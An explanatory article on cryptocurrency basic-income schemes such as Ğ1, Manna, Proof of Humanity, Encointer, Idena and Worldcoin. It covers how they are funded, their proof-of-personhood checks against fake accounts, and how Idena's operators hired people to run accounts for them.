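# Cryptocurrency basic-income schemes and what they show about distributing wealth by software

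## What is a cryptocurrency basic income, and how was it meant to work?

A cryptocurrency basic income is a regular payment, made in a digital token to every member of a scheme and administered by software instead of a welfare office. Dozens of projects have tried to run one since 2014, some for a single country and others for everyone in the world, but most have faded.

Basic income is an old proposal, unconnected to computers, to make a regular payment to every person in a group, with no test of need or work. Waldman (2015), in *Perspectives on a Universal Basic Income*, a talk to programmers in Silicon Valley, summarized it as "everybody gets a regular check, in identical amounts, just for breathing". The talk then raised two problems that cryptocurrency schemes also faced. Someone has to define "everybody" (children? felons? legal residents?), and someone has to pay.

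A blockchain is a ledger that many computers keep at once, so that no single party can secretly change it. A token is a unit of digital money or credit on that ledger. A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that holds or issues tokens automatically, according to its rules. Ethereum, a blockchain that opened in 2015, made these programs much easier to write. A private key is the secret code that controls an account. Anyone who has the key can spend the money in the account, and no bank can replace a lost key.

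A crude cryptocurrency basic income takes very little code, only a list of members and an instruction to send each of them ten tokens every Monday. *UniqueID* (2018), a proposal for digital identities, described building such a system as "just as easy as writing a simple smart-contract", given a trustworthy register of unique people. Most of the difficulty lies in creating that register, and the description leaves out what the tokens would buy.

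People also disagree about how much money counts as "basic". *Roadmap to a Government-Independent Basic Income (UBI) Digital Currency* (ahowitt, 2019), a long survey of the field, separates a subsistence view, in which the payment covers a person's needs, from a stimulus view, in which it only gives everyone some purchasing power. The people behind the crypto schemes mostly talked about subsistence, but their payments provided, at best, a little purchasing power.

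### One member, five steps

Rosa is a hypothetical phone repairer in a mid-sized town who hears about a scheme from a cousin. The details below come from different projects, but any scheme has to take her through the same five steps.

Before recipients hear about a scheme, somebody has to raise or create the money. In most projects, a programmer writes a contract that can issue new tokens, while in others a donor or investor provides dollars or bitcoin.

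Then Rosa registers. She installs a wallet, an app that generates her private key, and has to show that she is a real person with no other account. Computer scientists call any method of doing this proof of personhood, a term that Borge, Kokoris-Kogias and colleagues (2017), in *Proof-of-Personhood*, proposed as a new basis for running a blockchain. The threat is a Sybil attack, in which one person or group collects several shares by running many fake accounts. A welfare office has birth records and passports to fall back on. An app that anyone in the world can download has whatever Rosa is willing to give it: a phone number, a video, a scan of her eye, or a friend who will vouch for her. And the harm goes beyond the stolen shares. As USV's *An Overview of Blockchain-Based Universal Basic Income Projects* pointed out in 2018, fake accounts also destroy the public trust on which the token's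 value depends. (USV is Union Square Ventures, a New York venture capital firm.)

The third step is the payout. The contract checks that Rosa's account is on the register and credits her with the same amount as everyone else. Ğ1, a currency that began in France, issues one "universal dividend" a day to each member. According to *Who Watches the Watchmen*, a 2020 review of proof-of-personhood systems, the dividend was then 10.16 Ğ1, and the software recalculated it every six months as a fixed proportion of all the Ğ1 in existence. Manna paid weekly. SwiftDemand, a project from the same period, capped unclaimed income at seven days' worth, so members who waited longer to claim lost the excess.

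To buy groceries with her tokens, Rosa can either find a seller who accepts them or cash out, which means exchanging them for ordinary money. Neither is guaranteed, because a new currency is worthless until somebody agrees to take it. A project therefore needs enough sellers to make its token worth holding, a condition for which USV borrowed the phrase "Minimum Viable Economy." SwiftDemand ran a marketplace where members listed things for one another. Other projects tried to reach a critical mass of holders through referral bonuses. For example, projectUBU gave 1,000 tokens to the person who brought in a friend and 500 to the friend. USV wondered whether such bonuses would also reward fraud.

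Some schemes pushed users to spend quickly by charging demurrage, a fee that shrinks balances over time. At 12% a year, 100 tokens become 99 after a month. ProjectUBU charged 1% a year, and Solidar, which ran inside Facebook's messaging app, charged 20%.

This part of the design was modeled on complementary currencies, which people use alongside the national currency within a town, region or business network. Shops in western Massachusetts, for example, in effect give a 5% discount to customers who pay in BerkShares. Ithaca Hours, in New York State, attracted users although nobody promised to exchange the notes for dollars. To ahowitt, these were evidence that a currency can survive on local acceptance alone. But people got these currencies by selling or buying something within an existing community, while a worldwide app also has to find a community.

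Finally, people will eventually want to change the rules, perhaps to adjust the payment, tighten the identity check or lower the charge, and the software cannot make those decisions for them. Greg Slepak, a programmer who wrote an early specification called Group Currency, wanted members to decide. He told CCN, a cryptocurrency news site, that the software would pay a share of each member's income into a common fund unless the member opted out, and that only those who paid in could vote on how to spend it. GoodDollar, a later project, planned to hand control to a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO), which governs by online votes, some of them enforced by software. But many blockchain votes give more weight to people who hold more tokens. *Who Watches the Watchmen* observed that this had turned most blockchain governance into plutocracy, and USV noted that most of the projects it surveyed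 funded themselves by keeping a percentage of their own tokens.

### Three ways to fund the payment

Creating new tokens was by far the most popular method. It needs no donor, tax or permission, but it doesn't create anything to buy. Suppose 100,000 tokens exist and the market values them at $1,000 in all, or one cent each. The scheme then issues 10,000 more to its members. If demand for the token is unchanged, the 110,000 tokens are still worth $1,000 in all, or about 0.91 cents each. The members have received about $91, and the earlier holders have lost the same amount. New tokens therefore transfer wealth from existing holders to recipients, unless demand grows as fast as supply. Supporters answered that an economy with idle workers and unsold goods can absorb some new money without inflation, and ahowitt's essay bases its case for what it calls "monetary" basic income on this argument.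 The argument is reasonable for a national currency, which people need to pay their taxes, but no such requirement creates demand for a token.

A scheme can avoid the dilution by paying out the yield on a reserve, which is a stock of assets that backs a token so that holders can exchange it for something of value. If the assets earn interest, the scheme can distribute the interest and leave the capital alone. Alaska does something similar with its oil revenue and has paid residents a yearly dividend since 1982. GoodDollar applied the method to crypto. Supporters deposit funds, and the interest on them backs the tokens that members claim. According to Basic Income News' *Cryptocurrencies*, GoodDollar originated in a paper about giving small savers the same interest rates as large ones. The method is hard to scale because it needs a large reserve. At a yield of 4%, paying one dollar a day requires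 $9,125 of capital for every member.

The remaining method is to pass on money from outside, whether from donors, investors or taxpayers. FairShare, one of the earliest projects, used a program on Reddit to hand out donated bitcoin. A 2015 Meetup event notice lists Slepak and a colleague, Travis Uhrig, as presenting two designs, Group Currency, which creates new money, and Group Income, which pays members without doing so. Economists discussing basic income usually assume that taxes will fund it, but this is the one method a private scheme cannot use. Even a charge on balances inside the scheme works only on people who choose to stay, since, as ahowitt concedes, a currency outside government cannot tax people against their will.

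Real projects mixed the methods. Manna issued new tokens, but Breaker's *Can cryptocurrencies help pay for a basic income*, from 2018, reports that Manna's nonprofit sponsor also spent a large part of its donations buying manna on exchanges to keep the price above a floor. Recipients who sold their manna were in effect getting donors' money. Greshm, which did not use a blockchain, planned to start with one dollar in reserve for each unit it issued and later issue more units than it had dollars, much as a bank's deposits exceed its reserves.

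### Why the founders preferred software to a state

In May 2015 the journalist Nathan Schneider surveyed these projects in a Vice article, "The Cryptocurrency-Based Projects That Would Pay Everyone Just for Being Alive". Basic Income News (2015), a site that follows the policy debate, summarised their appeal as working outside the political process and making a difference immediately. In another summary of the article, it also listed voluntary membership and low transaction costs.

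Slepak made the administrative case to Motherboard, Vice's technology site, a few months later. He said that basic income needs a "tamper-proof ledger that can be audited by anyone", that governments lose track of money, and that software can send out payments more cheaply than an agency can. The article gives no figures for the saving. Love von Melen of Circles, a Berlin project, was more interested in borders, and told Breaker that taking the word "universal" seriously means reaching everyone without relying on governments. Eric Stetson, Manna's founder, thought a mobile phone number could take the place of citizenship. By an estimate cited in *Who Watches the Watchmen*, some 1.1 billion people have trouble with officially recognised identification, so there was a real need for an alternative.

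Others objected to the state on principle. Bitnation, founded in 2014, offered "opt-in" versions of government services and planned to include a basic income, although the programme missed its initial crowdfunding goal of $20,000. "We believe voluntary participation is the only morally defendable way of doing things," said its founder, Susanne Tarkowski Tempelhof. Amor Mundi (2015), a blog hostile to the whole enterprise, reprinted the passage and replied that poverty, fraud and blackmail put pressure on supposedly voluntary contracts all the time. A discussion group advertising on Meetup was more moderate, suggesting that a new currency might work on its own or might just push politicians to act sooner.

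Concern about automation was present from the start. Slepak expected self-driving vehicles to replace millions of drivers. P2P Foundation's *Why the Tech Elite Is Getting Behind Universal Basic Income* (2015) described the same worry among investors, including Albert Wenger of Union Square Ventures, and reported that Sam Altman, later a co-founder of Worldcoin, considered basic income an "obvious conclusion". The essay was sceptical, predicting that a basic income designed by venture capitalists would strengthen them.

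The case for software is strongest on delivery. A public ledger lets anyone check that each registered account received the same amount, but not who holds the account's private key. Cheap delivery also does little for people without a phone or an internet connection, which Basic Income News listed among the main drawbacks in 2015. *Who Watches the Watchmen* counted managing private keys and paying blockchain fees as barriers to entry too. The largest problem is funding. Because membership is voluntary, the founders avoid a fight over taxes, but they also have no tax revenue. Stetson hoped eventually to give everyone in the world a few hundred dollars a year, which would take roughly $1.5 trillion annually even at $200 each. By 2018 Manna had distributed tokens worth a little over $1 million to 200,000 people, or about five dollars each.

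### The main schemes

The eight projects in the table appear repeatedly in the history of the idea. "Unconfirmed" means it is unclear whether the scheme is still paying members in late 2026, and any date beside it comes from an earlier description.

| Scheme | Start | Identity check | Where the payment comes from | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auroracoin | 2014 | Iceland's national ID | Tokens created in advance | Still on exchange listings in May, with almost no trading |
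| Ğ1 | 2017 | Existing members vouch for new ones | New tokens | Unconfirmed; paying daily in 2020 |
| Manna | 2018 | Phone number | New tokens, with donations supporting the price | Unconfirmed; 200,000 recipients in 2018 |
| Idena | 2019 | Puzzles that people write and solve at a set time | New tokens | Unconfirmed; paying in 2020 |
| Circles | 2020 (prototype 2015) | Members choose whose tokens to trust | New tokens, a separate currency for each member | Unconfirmed |
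| GoodDollar | 2020 | Face scan | Yield on a reserve | Unconfirmed |
| Proof of Humanity | 2021 | Photo, video, a member's vouch, open challenge | New tokens | Unconfirmed; register described in 2025 |
| Worldcoin (now World) | 2023 | Iris scan | Tokens from a fixed supply | Operating; sells identity checks to businesses |

Of the two schemes with 2026 data, Auroracoin barely trades. CoinGecko, a price-tracking site, put the volume of its busiest trading pair at $27.23. Worldcoin is much larger and has moved furthest from the original idea. It gives people a token, WLD, in exchange for an iris scan (Weiss, 2025, *Americans can finally scan their eyeballs for crypto in return*). *World launches World ID suite for banks* (Abrams, 2026) reports that the company behind Worldcoin launched a version of its identity product for banks in October 2026, without naming a bank that used it. WLD traded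 at about 40 cents at the end of that month (EconoTimes, 2026, *Worldcoin Trades at $0.3957 as 24-Hour Reading Turns Negative*).

Some of the schemes in the table are not basic incomes by the strict definition. Auroracoin was a giveaway, since it handed out its tokens in only three rounds between 2014 and 2015, starting with 31.8 per claimant. Idena's members earned the equivalent of $50 to $60 a month in 2020, far more than Manna's, but they earned it by helping to run the network, which is closer to a wage. Several of these projects also paid the income partly for another purpose. *Who Watches the Watchmen* treats it as an incentive for people to join an identity register and keep their place on it honestly, and reports that nearly all the identity systems it reviewed paid a basic income or planned to.

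## How did the schemes try to ensure one account per person?

In most cryptocurrencies, a person gains nothing by opening extra accounts. Someone who splits $100 of bitcoin among ten accounts still has $100, and a miner who runs the same computers under ten names earns no more than under one. But a basic income is paid per account, so someone with ten accounts collects ten incomes. Elois, Cgeek and colleagues (2020) wrote in *Duniter technical description* that Bitcoin cannot share out its new coins equally because nobody knows which wallets belong to the same person.

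Promoters of new tokens had already faced this problem with airdrops, which are free handouts to many accounts. *Who Watches the Watchmen* reports that people very often collected several shares, even where promoters asked for a messaging account or a passport. Many promoters then switched to handing out tokens in proportion to what each account already held. Under that rule, people gain nothing by splitting a balance across accounts, but the richest receive the most, which defeats the purpose of a basic income. To pay people equally, a scheme has to find out which accounts belong to different people.

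### The attacker's sum

Whether it pays to make a fake account is a matter of arithmetic. Let V be the value of the payments that one fake account collects if nobody notices it, k the cost of making it, q the chance that it escapes notice, and D a deposit that its owner forfeits if somebody exposes it. Assume that an exposed account collects nothing. Then:

expected gain = qV − k − (1 − q)D

Suppose a fake account costs $10 to make and requires a $50 deposit, which the attacker loses if the fake is caught, and half of all fakes are caught. If an undetected account would collect $50, the attacker collects $25 on average, pays $10 to make the account and loses an average of $25 in deposit, for an average loss of $10. If it would collect $100, the attacker collects $50 on average and makes a profit of $15. The attacker breaks even at $70, and above that does best by making as many accounts as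 possible.

So bigger payments need stronger checks. At $200 per account, the same scheme would have to raise its deposit from $50 to at least $180 to make cheating pointless, and honest members would have to find that money too. Most people who need a basic income cannot lock up an amount close to what they hope to receive. Raising k has a similar drawback, because honest members would also have to supply the documents, travel or wait.

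V, the amount a fake account can earn, depends on time and on the token's price. Weekly payments add up until somebody removes the account, so an expiry date on membership limits the total. If nobody wants the token, V is close to zero, so a failing scheme may have few fake accounts only because its money isn't worth stealing.

BrightID is an identity register built from members' social connections. According to *Who Watches the Watchmen*, Hedge for Humanity, a US charity that sponsored BrightID, planned to pay each user a dollar a month, partly to attract attackers so that the developers could see where the register was weak.

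### Ğ1's web of trust

Ğ1 (pronounced "June") runs on Duniter, free software written by volunteers. Existing members vouch for new ones in a register known as a web of trust. Duniter's *Deep-dive into the Web of Trust* explains that the volunteers decided against using government identity documents because the currency would then depend on states, and because homeless people and others without papers might be unable to join.

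Suppose Rosa, the phone repairer, wants to join. According to Duniter's *Become member*, she should first get to know some members in person. Each member who vouches for her publishes a signed "certification" on the blockchain that she is a living person with no other member account. Members accept a licence to certify only people they know, either from meeting them or well enough to reach them through several channels, such as phone, email and video calls. Rosa needs five certifications and has two months to complete her application. A member can issue only one certification every five days and have no more than 100 active at a time.

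Rosa's five certifications are not enough if her sponsors have few ties outside their own group. The software also applies a "distance rule", which starts from well-connected members called referents. A referent has both given and received more certifications than the fifth root of the total membership. With 8,449 members, the fifth root is 6.1, so a referent needs at least seven in each direction. For Rosa to pass, chains of at most five certifications must lead to her from at least 80% of the referents. (Duniter's *Web of trust*, a later page, gives six.)

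The designers chose 80% because, if every referent had to be within range, a group of fake accounts could become referents, stay far from everybody else and block all newcomers.

Membership lapses unless the member renews it every year, so the accounts of members who die do not keep receiving income for long. Certifications expire after two years, so members can remove a suspected cheat by not certifying the account again. The designers considered a one-year limit too short, because a member who certifies somebody every five days needs 495 days to issue all 100 certifications.

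Duniter's rules are meant to keep large frauds slow and their effect on the money supply negligible, not to stop every cheat. Members are supposed to deal with small frauds themselves. Duniter compares the web of trust to a town that supplies water and electricity but is not responsible for burglaries.

By the designers' own formula, the number of fake accounts that attackers can create depends heavily on their place in the web. Suppose that five members conspire and that everybody, real or fake, issues up to 50 certifications. If the conspirators are four steps away from the nearest 80% of referents, they can create 45 fakes. At three steps they can create 495, and at two steps almost 5,000. A small group of well-connected members is therefore far more dangerous than a larger group of obscure ones.

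The same limit also restricts honest growth. A member who gives 50 certifications can support ten newcomers, since each newcomer needs five. Multiplying by ten over four further steps gives about 50 × 10,000, or half a million members. The designers thought the ceiling was higher, perhaps several million, and Elois and colleagues put it at around 16 million. A currency with these settings could not pay everyone in the world, and the designers hoped that other regions would start their own.

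### How many fakes could five members make?

*Analysis of the Sybil defense of Duniter-based cryptocurrencies* (Isenmann, 2025) is an outside mathematical study of a simplified version of the web of trust. This version keeps the limits on certifications and the distance rule, but leaves out the waiting times and the removal of members who stop meeting the rules.

In theory, attackers could create about 20 billion fake members under Ğ1's settings, more than twice the number of people alive. A fake needs five certifications, but only one has to come from the attackers, because earlier fakes can supply the other four. Each new fake can then give 100 certifications. It uses about four on other fakes at the same distance from the attackers, which leaves 96 for the next layer. Each layer can therefore be up to 96 times as large as the one before, until the distance rule stops the process after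 five layers.

That would require every referent to certify every attacker. Isenmann dismisses this as unrealistic, citing anthropologist Robin Dunbar's estimate that people can maintain stable relationships with only about 150 others.

The second result uses the actual web of April 2020, which had 2,590 members. Isenmann drew 100,000 random groups of five members and calculated how many fakes each group could create by a simple recipe. The five attackers each use their 100 certifications on the same fakes. Every five fakes then certify up to 100 more, and so on until the distance rule blocks them. Most groups could create only the first layer of about 100 fakes. A few got a second layer past the distance rule and reached about 1,500.

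A hundred fake accounts would have received just under 4% of the new money, which a currency can survive. Fifteen hundred would have received more than a third. The typical figure also understates the risk, because attackers are not a random sample of members. Anyone planning a fraud would try to recruit well-connected members or spend a year or two becoming well connected. Isenmann also points out that the recipe is inefficient, so a cleverer group in the same position could probably create more fakes.

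The omitted waiting times would slow the attackers. Under Ğ1's real rules, five attackers following the recipe would need 495 days to certify their first hundred fakes, and other members might notice. But the omitted removals could help the attackers. Isenmann suggests that a large enough block of fake referents could push honest members out of range and off the register.

Tighter rules would not easily prevent fake accounts, because the software cannot distinguish five honest people introducing their friends from five dishonest people introducing invented ones. Any rule that blocked every fake account would also stop all new members from joining.

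No rule about certifications can catch a person who makes real friends under two names. *Who Watches the Watchmen* raises this objection to webs of trust in general. A man could attend Ğ1 markets in Lille under one name and in Toulouse under another, and five people in each town could certify him in good faith. The review found no evidence in 2020 that webs of trust could withstand several kinds of attack at once. Members roughly estimated, though they disagreed, that a dividend was worth around $30 a month at the time, or $720 over two years. The rules published in 2018 required no deposit, so D is zero in the attacker's calculation, and the man would risk only the months he had spent making friends.

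### Nine years of Ğ1

The project began in 2013 under the name uCoin and launched its currency on 8 March 2017. The organisers had to choose the 59 founding members by hand because the distance rule cannot work without existing members. Membership then grew slowly.

| Date | Members |
|---|---|
| March 2017 | 59 |
| May 2018 | 1,000 |
| April 2019 | 2,128 |
| April 2020 | 2,590 |
| December 2021 | More than 4,000 |
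| September 2023 | 8,449 |

These numbers are small compared with the 200,000 people who had received Manna by 2018, but the count is stricter because anyone who stops renewing drops out of it within a year.

In *Do you trade with your friends or become friends with your trading partners?*, Gensollen and Latapy (2020) compared 19,049 certifications with 38,296 payments from the currency's first two years, using the whole blockchain as of April 2019. Members paid almost exclusively people they were already connected to through certifications, but formed most of their new connections with people they never traded with. That makes sense if people collect certifications mainly to secure their membership. People used the currency lightly, making about ten payments per account over the two years.

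The study also shows that the system limits members' privacy. Because the register and the payments are on the same public blockchain, the two researchers could see which member had paid which other member, and when. Members can choose a pseudonym, but everyone who certified them knows who they are.

Certification also takes up honest members' time. Duniter's *Pourquoi changer de la V1 (version actuelle) à la V2*, which sets out the faults of the original software, lists members' difficulty in coordinating to certify a newcomer before the deadline. A willing sponsor may be unable to sign because they have certified somebody else that week. Joining is harder for people with no members nearby, who have to travel or wait for a local group to form. The currency has spread mainly in France and neighbouring countries.

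The payment rule comes from Stéphane Laborde, whose theory of money, published in 2010, inspired the project. The half-yearly change in the daily dividend follows a formula:

new dividend = old dividend + c² × (M ÷ N)

Here M is all the money in existence and N is the number of members, so M ÷ N is the average money per member. The constant c is a growth rate, which a version of Duniter's code sets at 4.88% per half-year, or 10% a year. The following example treats each half-year's payments as one sum. At the 2020 rate of 10.16 Ğ1 a day, a member received about 1,849 Ğ1 over 182 days. If there were 10,000 Ğ1 per member (an invented figure), the next half-year's total would rise by 0.0488² × 10,000, or about 24 Ğ1, which would raise the daily dividend to 10.29 Ğ1.

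With a steady membership, the payments eventually settle at 4.88% of the average holding every half-year. They reduce the share of the money held by people with much more than the average and increase the share held by people with little. This resembles demurrage on large balances, except that nobody's balance goes down. Laborde wanted to avoid favouring early members the way Bitcoin does. Duniter's stated goal is to let each person create the same percentage of the money supply over 40 years.

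Ğ1 has outlasted most of its contemporaries on very little money. According to Duniter's *The Ğ1 currency*, two crowdfunding campaigns raised about €55,500 for a rewrite of the software, and ADEME, the French environment agency, contributed €35,000. The old blockchain stopped on 7 March 2026, and the new one paid its first dividend the next day, the ninth anniversary of Ğ1's launch. The membership rules stayed almost the same, as Duniter had promised in *Ce qui ne va pas changer* ("What will not change"). In November 2026 volunteers on Duniter's technical forum were still discussing faults on the live chain.

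One of those faults allowed Ğ1 identities to be revoked without their owners' consent, and an urgent fix appeared on the forum in October 2026. A register designed to keep out fake people can also remove real ones, who then lose the income.

Ğ1's survival is only modest evidence that its checks work, because its money is hard to spend outside its own community, so a thief would mostly have to trade with the people being robbed.

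### Proof of Humanity's video, deposit and court

A web of trust needs somebody who already knows the newcomer, whereas Proof of Humanity, a register on the Ethereum blockchain, was meant to work among strangers. Its designers came from Kleros, a project that settles disputes online by paying holders of its token to act as jurors.

*Who Watches the Watchmen* described the procedure in 2020, shortly before the register opened. Rosa would submit a photo, a short biography and a video of herself, all of which would be stored publicly. An existing member would vouch for her and put down a deposit. Anyone who thought she was already registered or did not exist could challenge her entry, and the Kleros court would decide. If the jurors upheld the challenge, the member who vouched for her would lose the deposit and their own place on the register, and the challenger would collect the deposit.

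The bounty replaces a paid staff of inspectors, but it works only if there is enough fraud to find. Suppose that checking an entry takes $2 worth of a volunteer's time and a successful challenge pays $50. Checking is then profitable only if more than 4% of entries are fake. Below that, people who check for the money will lose money and give up, and fakes can multiply until checking is profitable again. Some people will check anyway for the good of the project. A larger deposit lowers the threshold, but it also makes honest members more reluctant to vouch.

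Duplicates are harder to find than obvious fakes, because somebody has to compare each new face with every face already on the register. Building a register of 10,000 members this way means comparing about 50 million pairs, which people cannot do by eye. In practice they need face-matching software, which makes mistakes, and the jurors have to decide whether two similar faces belong to one person, to twins or to strangers.

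The review left open whether the rewards and punishments would be enough to prevent dishonest vouching. Two of its authors had informally helped the project, so they had no obvious reason to be harsh. The court's decisions can't show how much fraud there is, because jurors see only the entries that somebody challenges, and a fake that fools everyone goes unchallenged.

Humanity DAO, an older and separate register with a similar name, opened in May 2019. Applicants submitted a social media profile and a fee, and existing members voted on whether to admit them. It approved around 640 people. Its basic income came from a fund of only 2,500 Dai, a token designed to be worth a dollar, and paid one Dai a month to each early applicant who claimed it. In the most harmful attack, which had little to do with fake profiles, somebody changed the smart contract so that joining became prohibitively expensive.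 The founders had deliberately given up most of their power over the software and could do very little. They shut the project in January 2020. Calculating an attacker's profit from the payments leaves out this risk, because an attacker may instead want control of the register.

For honest members, Proof of Humanity's main drawback is the loss of privacy. Each member permanently publishes their face and voice next to an account that receives money. This may be tolerable for some people but dangerous for somebody hiding from a violent partner or a government. Newcomers also need a member willing to risk a deposit on them.

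### What AI-made faces change

Proof of Humanity's check works only if a convincing video of a person who does not exist is expensive to make. GoodDollar's face scans depend on a similar condition. AI-made faces also get around the search for duplicates, because a cheat can register 100 times with a different generated face each time and leave no matching entries. Without a match, a challenger has to persuade jurors that the person in a video is not real.

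Generated video lowers k, the cost of a fake, and raises q, the chance that it escapes notice. In the earlier example, the attacker lost $10 on average when the payment was $50. If generated video cuts the cost of a fake from $10 to $1 and raises the chance of escaping notice from 50% to 90%, the attacker gains $39 on average. The break-even payment falls from $70 to less than $7. To make a $50 payment safe again through deposits alone, the scheme would have to demand a deposit of $440. These numbers are illustrative, but they show why a scheme cannot easily solve the problem with larger deposits, since the threat of losing a deposit has little effect when fakes are rarely caught.

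In 2020, *Who Watches the Watchmen* suggested that video checks could work as long as AI-generated people still looked slightly wrong. It also reported that AI teams could already solve 60–76% of Idena's picture puzzles, compared with 95% for humans.

Mukherjee, Schmitt and colleagues (2023) expected tests of humanity to remain an arms race. They compared real and fake social media accounts and found few differences that would help an ordinary reader tell them apart. One of the accounts they could confirm as genuine belonged to someone they knew personally.

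In July 2026 Bryan Ford, a computer scientist at the Swiss university EPFL and a co-author of the 2017 paper that proposed proof of personhood, told an audience that fakery was "exploding", especially with AI. The slides, *Democratic Voting in DAOs* (Ford, 2026), illustrate the point with a newspaper article from January 2020 but do not measure how often forged videos defeat identity checks. There is little doubt that fakery is increasing, but a scheme would need to know how often it succeeds to choose its deposit.

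Webs of trust are also vulnerable to forgery, though less so. Ğ1's licence lets members certify people they know through video calls and messages, which a patient forger could exploit. Members who certify only people they have met in person avoid this problem.

### Encointer's simultaneous meetings

Encointer, a project in Zurich, relies on the fact that nobody can be in two places at once. It holds regular in-person meetings, all at the same time, and its software issues new coins to the members who attend.

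Ford has promoted such meetings since 2008 under the name "pseudonym parties". In the basic version, people gather in a lobby before a deadline, when the organisers close the doors to latecomers. Everyone inside receives one digital token on the way out. Nobody has to show a passport or give a name, because the organisers only count people. If other towns close their doors at the same moment, nobody can collect a token in Zurich and then take a train to Bern for another. For a worldwide version, Ford suggests a few groups of time zones, since people in Zurich and Auckland would struggle to agree on an hour. Someone might then collect one token in Europe and another in Asia, but would have to pay for the flight.

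Forged videos don't work at such an in-person meeting, and an attacker who wants ten accounts needs ten people. The attacker can still hire them, just as people were hired to solve Idena's puzzles.

A more basic difficulty is that the software cannot check whether a meeting took place, so a dozen friends could report a meeting of 200 people that never happened. Mukherjee and colleagues argue that the problem is general, and that a system with no central authority cannot verify at the same time that users are human, that they are where they say they are, and that each has only one identity. They call this the Ghost Trilemma. The best way to check a location remotely is to time a device's reply, which takes thousandths of a second. A task that tests whether the user is human takes a person several seconds, so a fast reply shows only where the device is. Checking that each user has only one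 identity usually requires a trusted issuer, such as a company that makes security keys. Mukherjee and colleagues sketch a proof of the trilemma and say that a full one may be difficult, because the problem involves human behaviour.

People at an in-person meeting can check that nobody there claims more than one account, but everyone else has to trust their report. Organisers therefore need witnesses whom the local group did not choose. They can, for example, send some participants to meetings with strangers. This makes a false report harder to arrange but makes meetings less convenient.

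Honest members bear a heavier burden than with a vouch or a video because the tokens expire, as *Who Watches the Watchmen* notes, so everyone has to keep attending. If a meeting takes two hours including travel and brings in $10, a member earns $5 an hour, and the payment begins to look like a wage for attending. People who cannot attend because of distance, work, illness or caring for somebody get nothing. Ford has suggested attaching the checks to events that already draw a crowd, such as conferences, religious rituals and civic ceremonies. This would add almost no burden for people who already go to those events, but it would not help people who cannot leave home.

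## What happened when real people handed their accounts to others?

Idena works like Encointer's simultaneous meetings, but online. Its members all solve timed picture puzzles at the same moment, because hardly anybody can take two such tests at once. The puzzles kept bots out from the launch in August 2019 until at least May 2022. But by then 23 operators controlled about 40% of the accounts, mostly, it seems, by hiring real people to solve the puzzles.

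The fullest account is *The Silent Strings of Proof of Personhood* (Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman, 2024), which combines Idena's public transaction records with messages from the operators. Nikulin is a founder of Idena, and both Nikulin and Berman hold its token, iDNA, but Ohlhaver does not.

### Six puzzles in two minutes

Each puzzle, which Idena calls a flip, shows the same four pictures in two different orders. Only one order tells a story, such as somebody planting a seed, watering it and picking a tomato. Members create the puzzles from pairs of random words, so an attacker cannot learn a fixed set of answers. The puzzle's creator doesn't tell the software which order is right. The software accepts an answer if about two-thirds of the solvers agree on it, and otherwise discards the puzzle.

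Sessions are held every one to three weeks, less often as the network grows. They now start at 15:00 UTC, which is breakfast time in San Francisco and around midnight in Tokyo. Members have less than two minutes to solve six puzzles, then half an hour to judge 25 to 30 more. According to Idena's *FAQ*, a member needs at least 60% in the short test and an average of at least 75% over the last ten. Anyone who misses or fails too many sessions loses the account. The project concedes that people whose disabilities prevent them from solving the puzzles cannot join. Based on anecdotes, Ohlhaver and colleagues think a few very quick people can run two accounts, and very rarely three.

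Idena's goal was "one person, one vote, one reward". Half of the new tokens went to members for passing sessions and for related work such as writing puzzles. The other half went to members who ran a node, a computer that helps maintain the blockchain. Members voted for a change to the rules by installing the new version of the software on their nodes.

To stop people selling their accounts, Idena locks up 20% of everything an account earns. The owner can withdraw this stake only by closing the account. Suppose Rosa has $40 locked up and sells her account by giving a buyer the private key. She still has a copy of the key, so she can close the account the next day and take the $40. The buyer would be left with nothing, so anyone who understands the rules will refuse to buy. The stake grows as the account ages, which increases the buyer's risk. Ohlhaver and colleagues found that the locked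 stake largely prevented the kind of account trading that later troubled Worldcoin.

The founders had also considered hired workers. In the FAQ they argued, wrongly, that an attacker would have to coordinate many people at the same time, and that the workers might prefer to use those two minutes to validate their own accounts.

### Hiring people instead of buying accounts

The locked stake deters buyers only if the seller knows the private key, so operators set up accounts whose keys the workers never saw.

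Idena gained more than 6,000 accounts in its first 18 months, mostly from blockchain enthusiasts. As it grew, groups of accounts began sending their earnings to a single address at the same moment. The money then went to exchanges and never returned to the accounts. Modified versions of Idena's software also appeared that let people take part in sessions without seeing their keys, and one listed change was to "remove dangerous buttons". In December 2020 a Russian operator told the Idena team about running a "human pool" of more than 500 people, who were paid in local currency for attending sessions or recruiting others.

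Ohlhaver and colleagues call this puppeteering. Some of the "puppets" did not know their account had a key. Others had seen the key but did not understand that it controlled the money.

From January 2020 to May 2022, an account earned between $1.60 and $98 a session, with a median of $14. Ohlhaver and colleagues estimated the median hourly wage at $0.72 in Indonesia and $2.18 in Russia, where they had confirmed that operators were hiring. Average hourly earnings were higher, at $1.10 and $4.21. They assumed that each session took 15 minutes of work, which makes the median reward $56 an hour. That rate is probably too high, because the 15 minutes leave out most of the half-hour for judging puzzles and the time needed to write new ones. But even if a session took an hour, $14 would be 19 times the median hourly wage in Indonesia and six times that in Russia.

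An operator who paid a worker one or two dollars would have kept most of the $14. But there are no records of what workers received, so the operators' share is an estimate that assumes roughly local wages. The margin also depended on the token's price. At $1.60 for an hour's work, an operator could still have made a little money in Indonesia but not in Russia.

To warn the workers, Idena began watermarking the puzzles with its web address in December 2020, so that they would know whose test they were taking. Few reacted, and the project dropped the watermarks in August 2022. The developers also did not always know who was contacting them. A user who asked them to improve the mobile app in September 2021 later turned out to be an Indonesian operator with more than 1,400 paid accounts.

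### Why large pools won

Members considered expelling the known pools but expected them to return secretly. In March 2021 Idena instead let accounts delegate openly to a pool, which would run one node for all of them. This let members use a pool without giving anyone their private keys.

The terms strongly favoured the operator. An account's spendable rewards went to the pool, and the operator decided how much to pass on. The operator could also close the account and take its stake, which had previously protected members from buyers. In return, a pool had only one vote, however many accounts it contained.

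Ohlhaver and colleagues express the effect on a pool's profit per session in two formulas:

before: profit = a(c + m − t − n)

after: profit = a(c + m − t) − n

Here a is the number of accounts, c is the reward for a session, m is the reward for running a node, t is the cost of the worker's time, and n is the cost of a node. Before the change, a pool paid for a node for every account, but afterwards it paid for only one node in total.

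midenaio (2022), in *IIP-5*, one of Idena's numbered proposals for new rules, put the cost of renting a node at $7 to $10 a month, or about $4 per two-week session. Suppose that c and m are $3 each and t is $1. An independent member then makes $1 a session. A pool of 100 accounts would have made $100 before the change but makes $496 after it.

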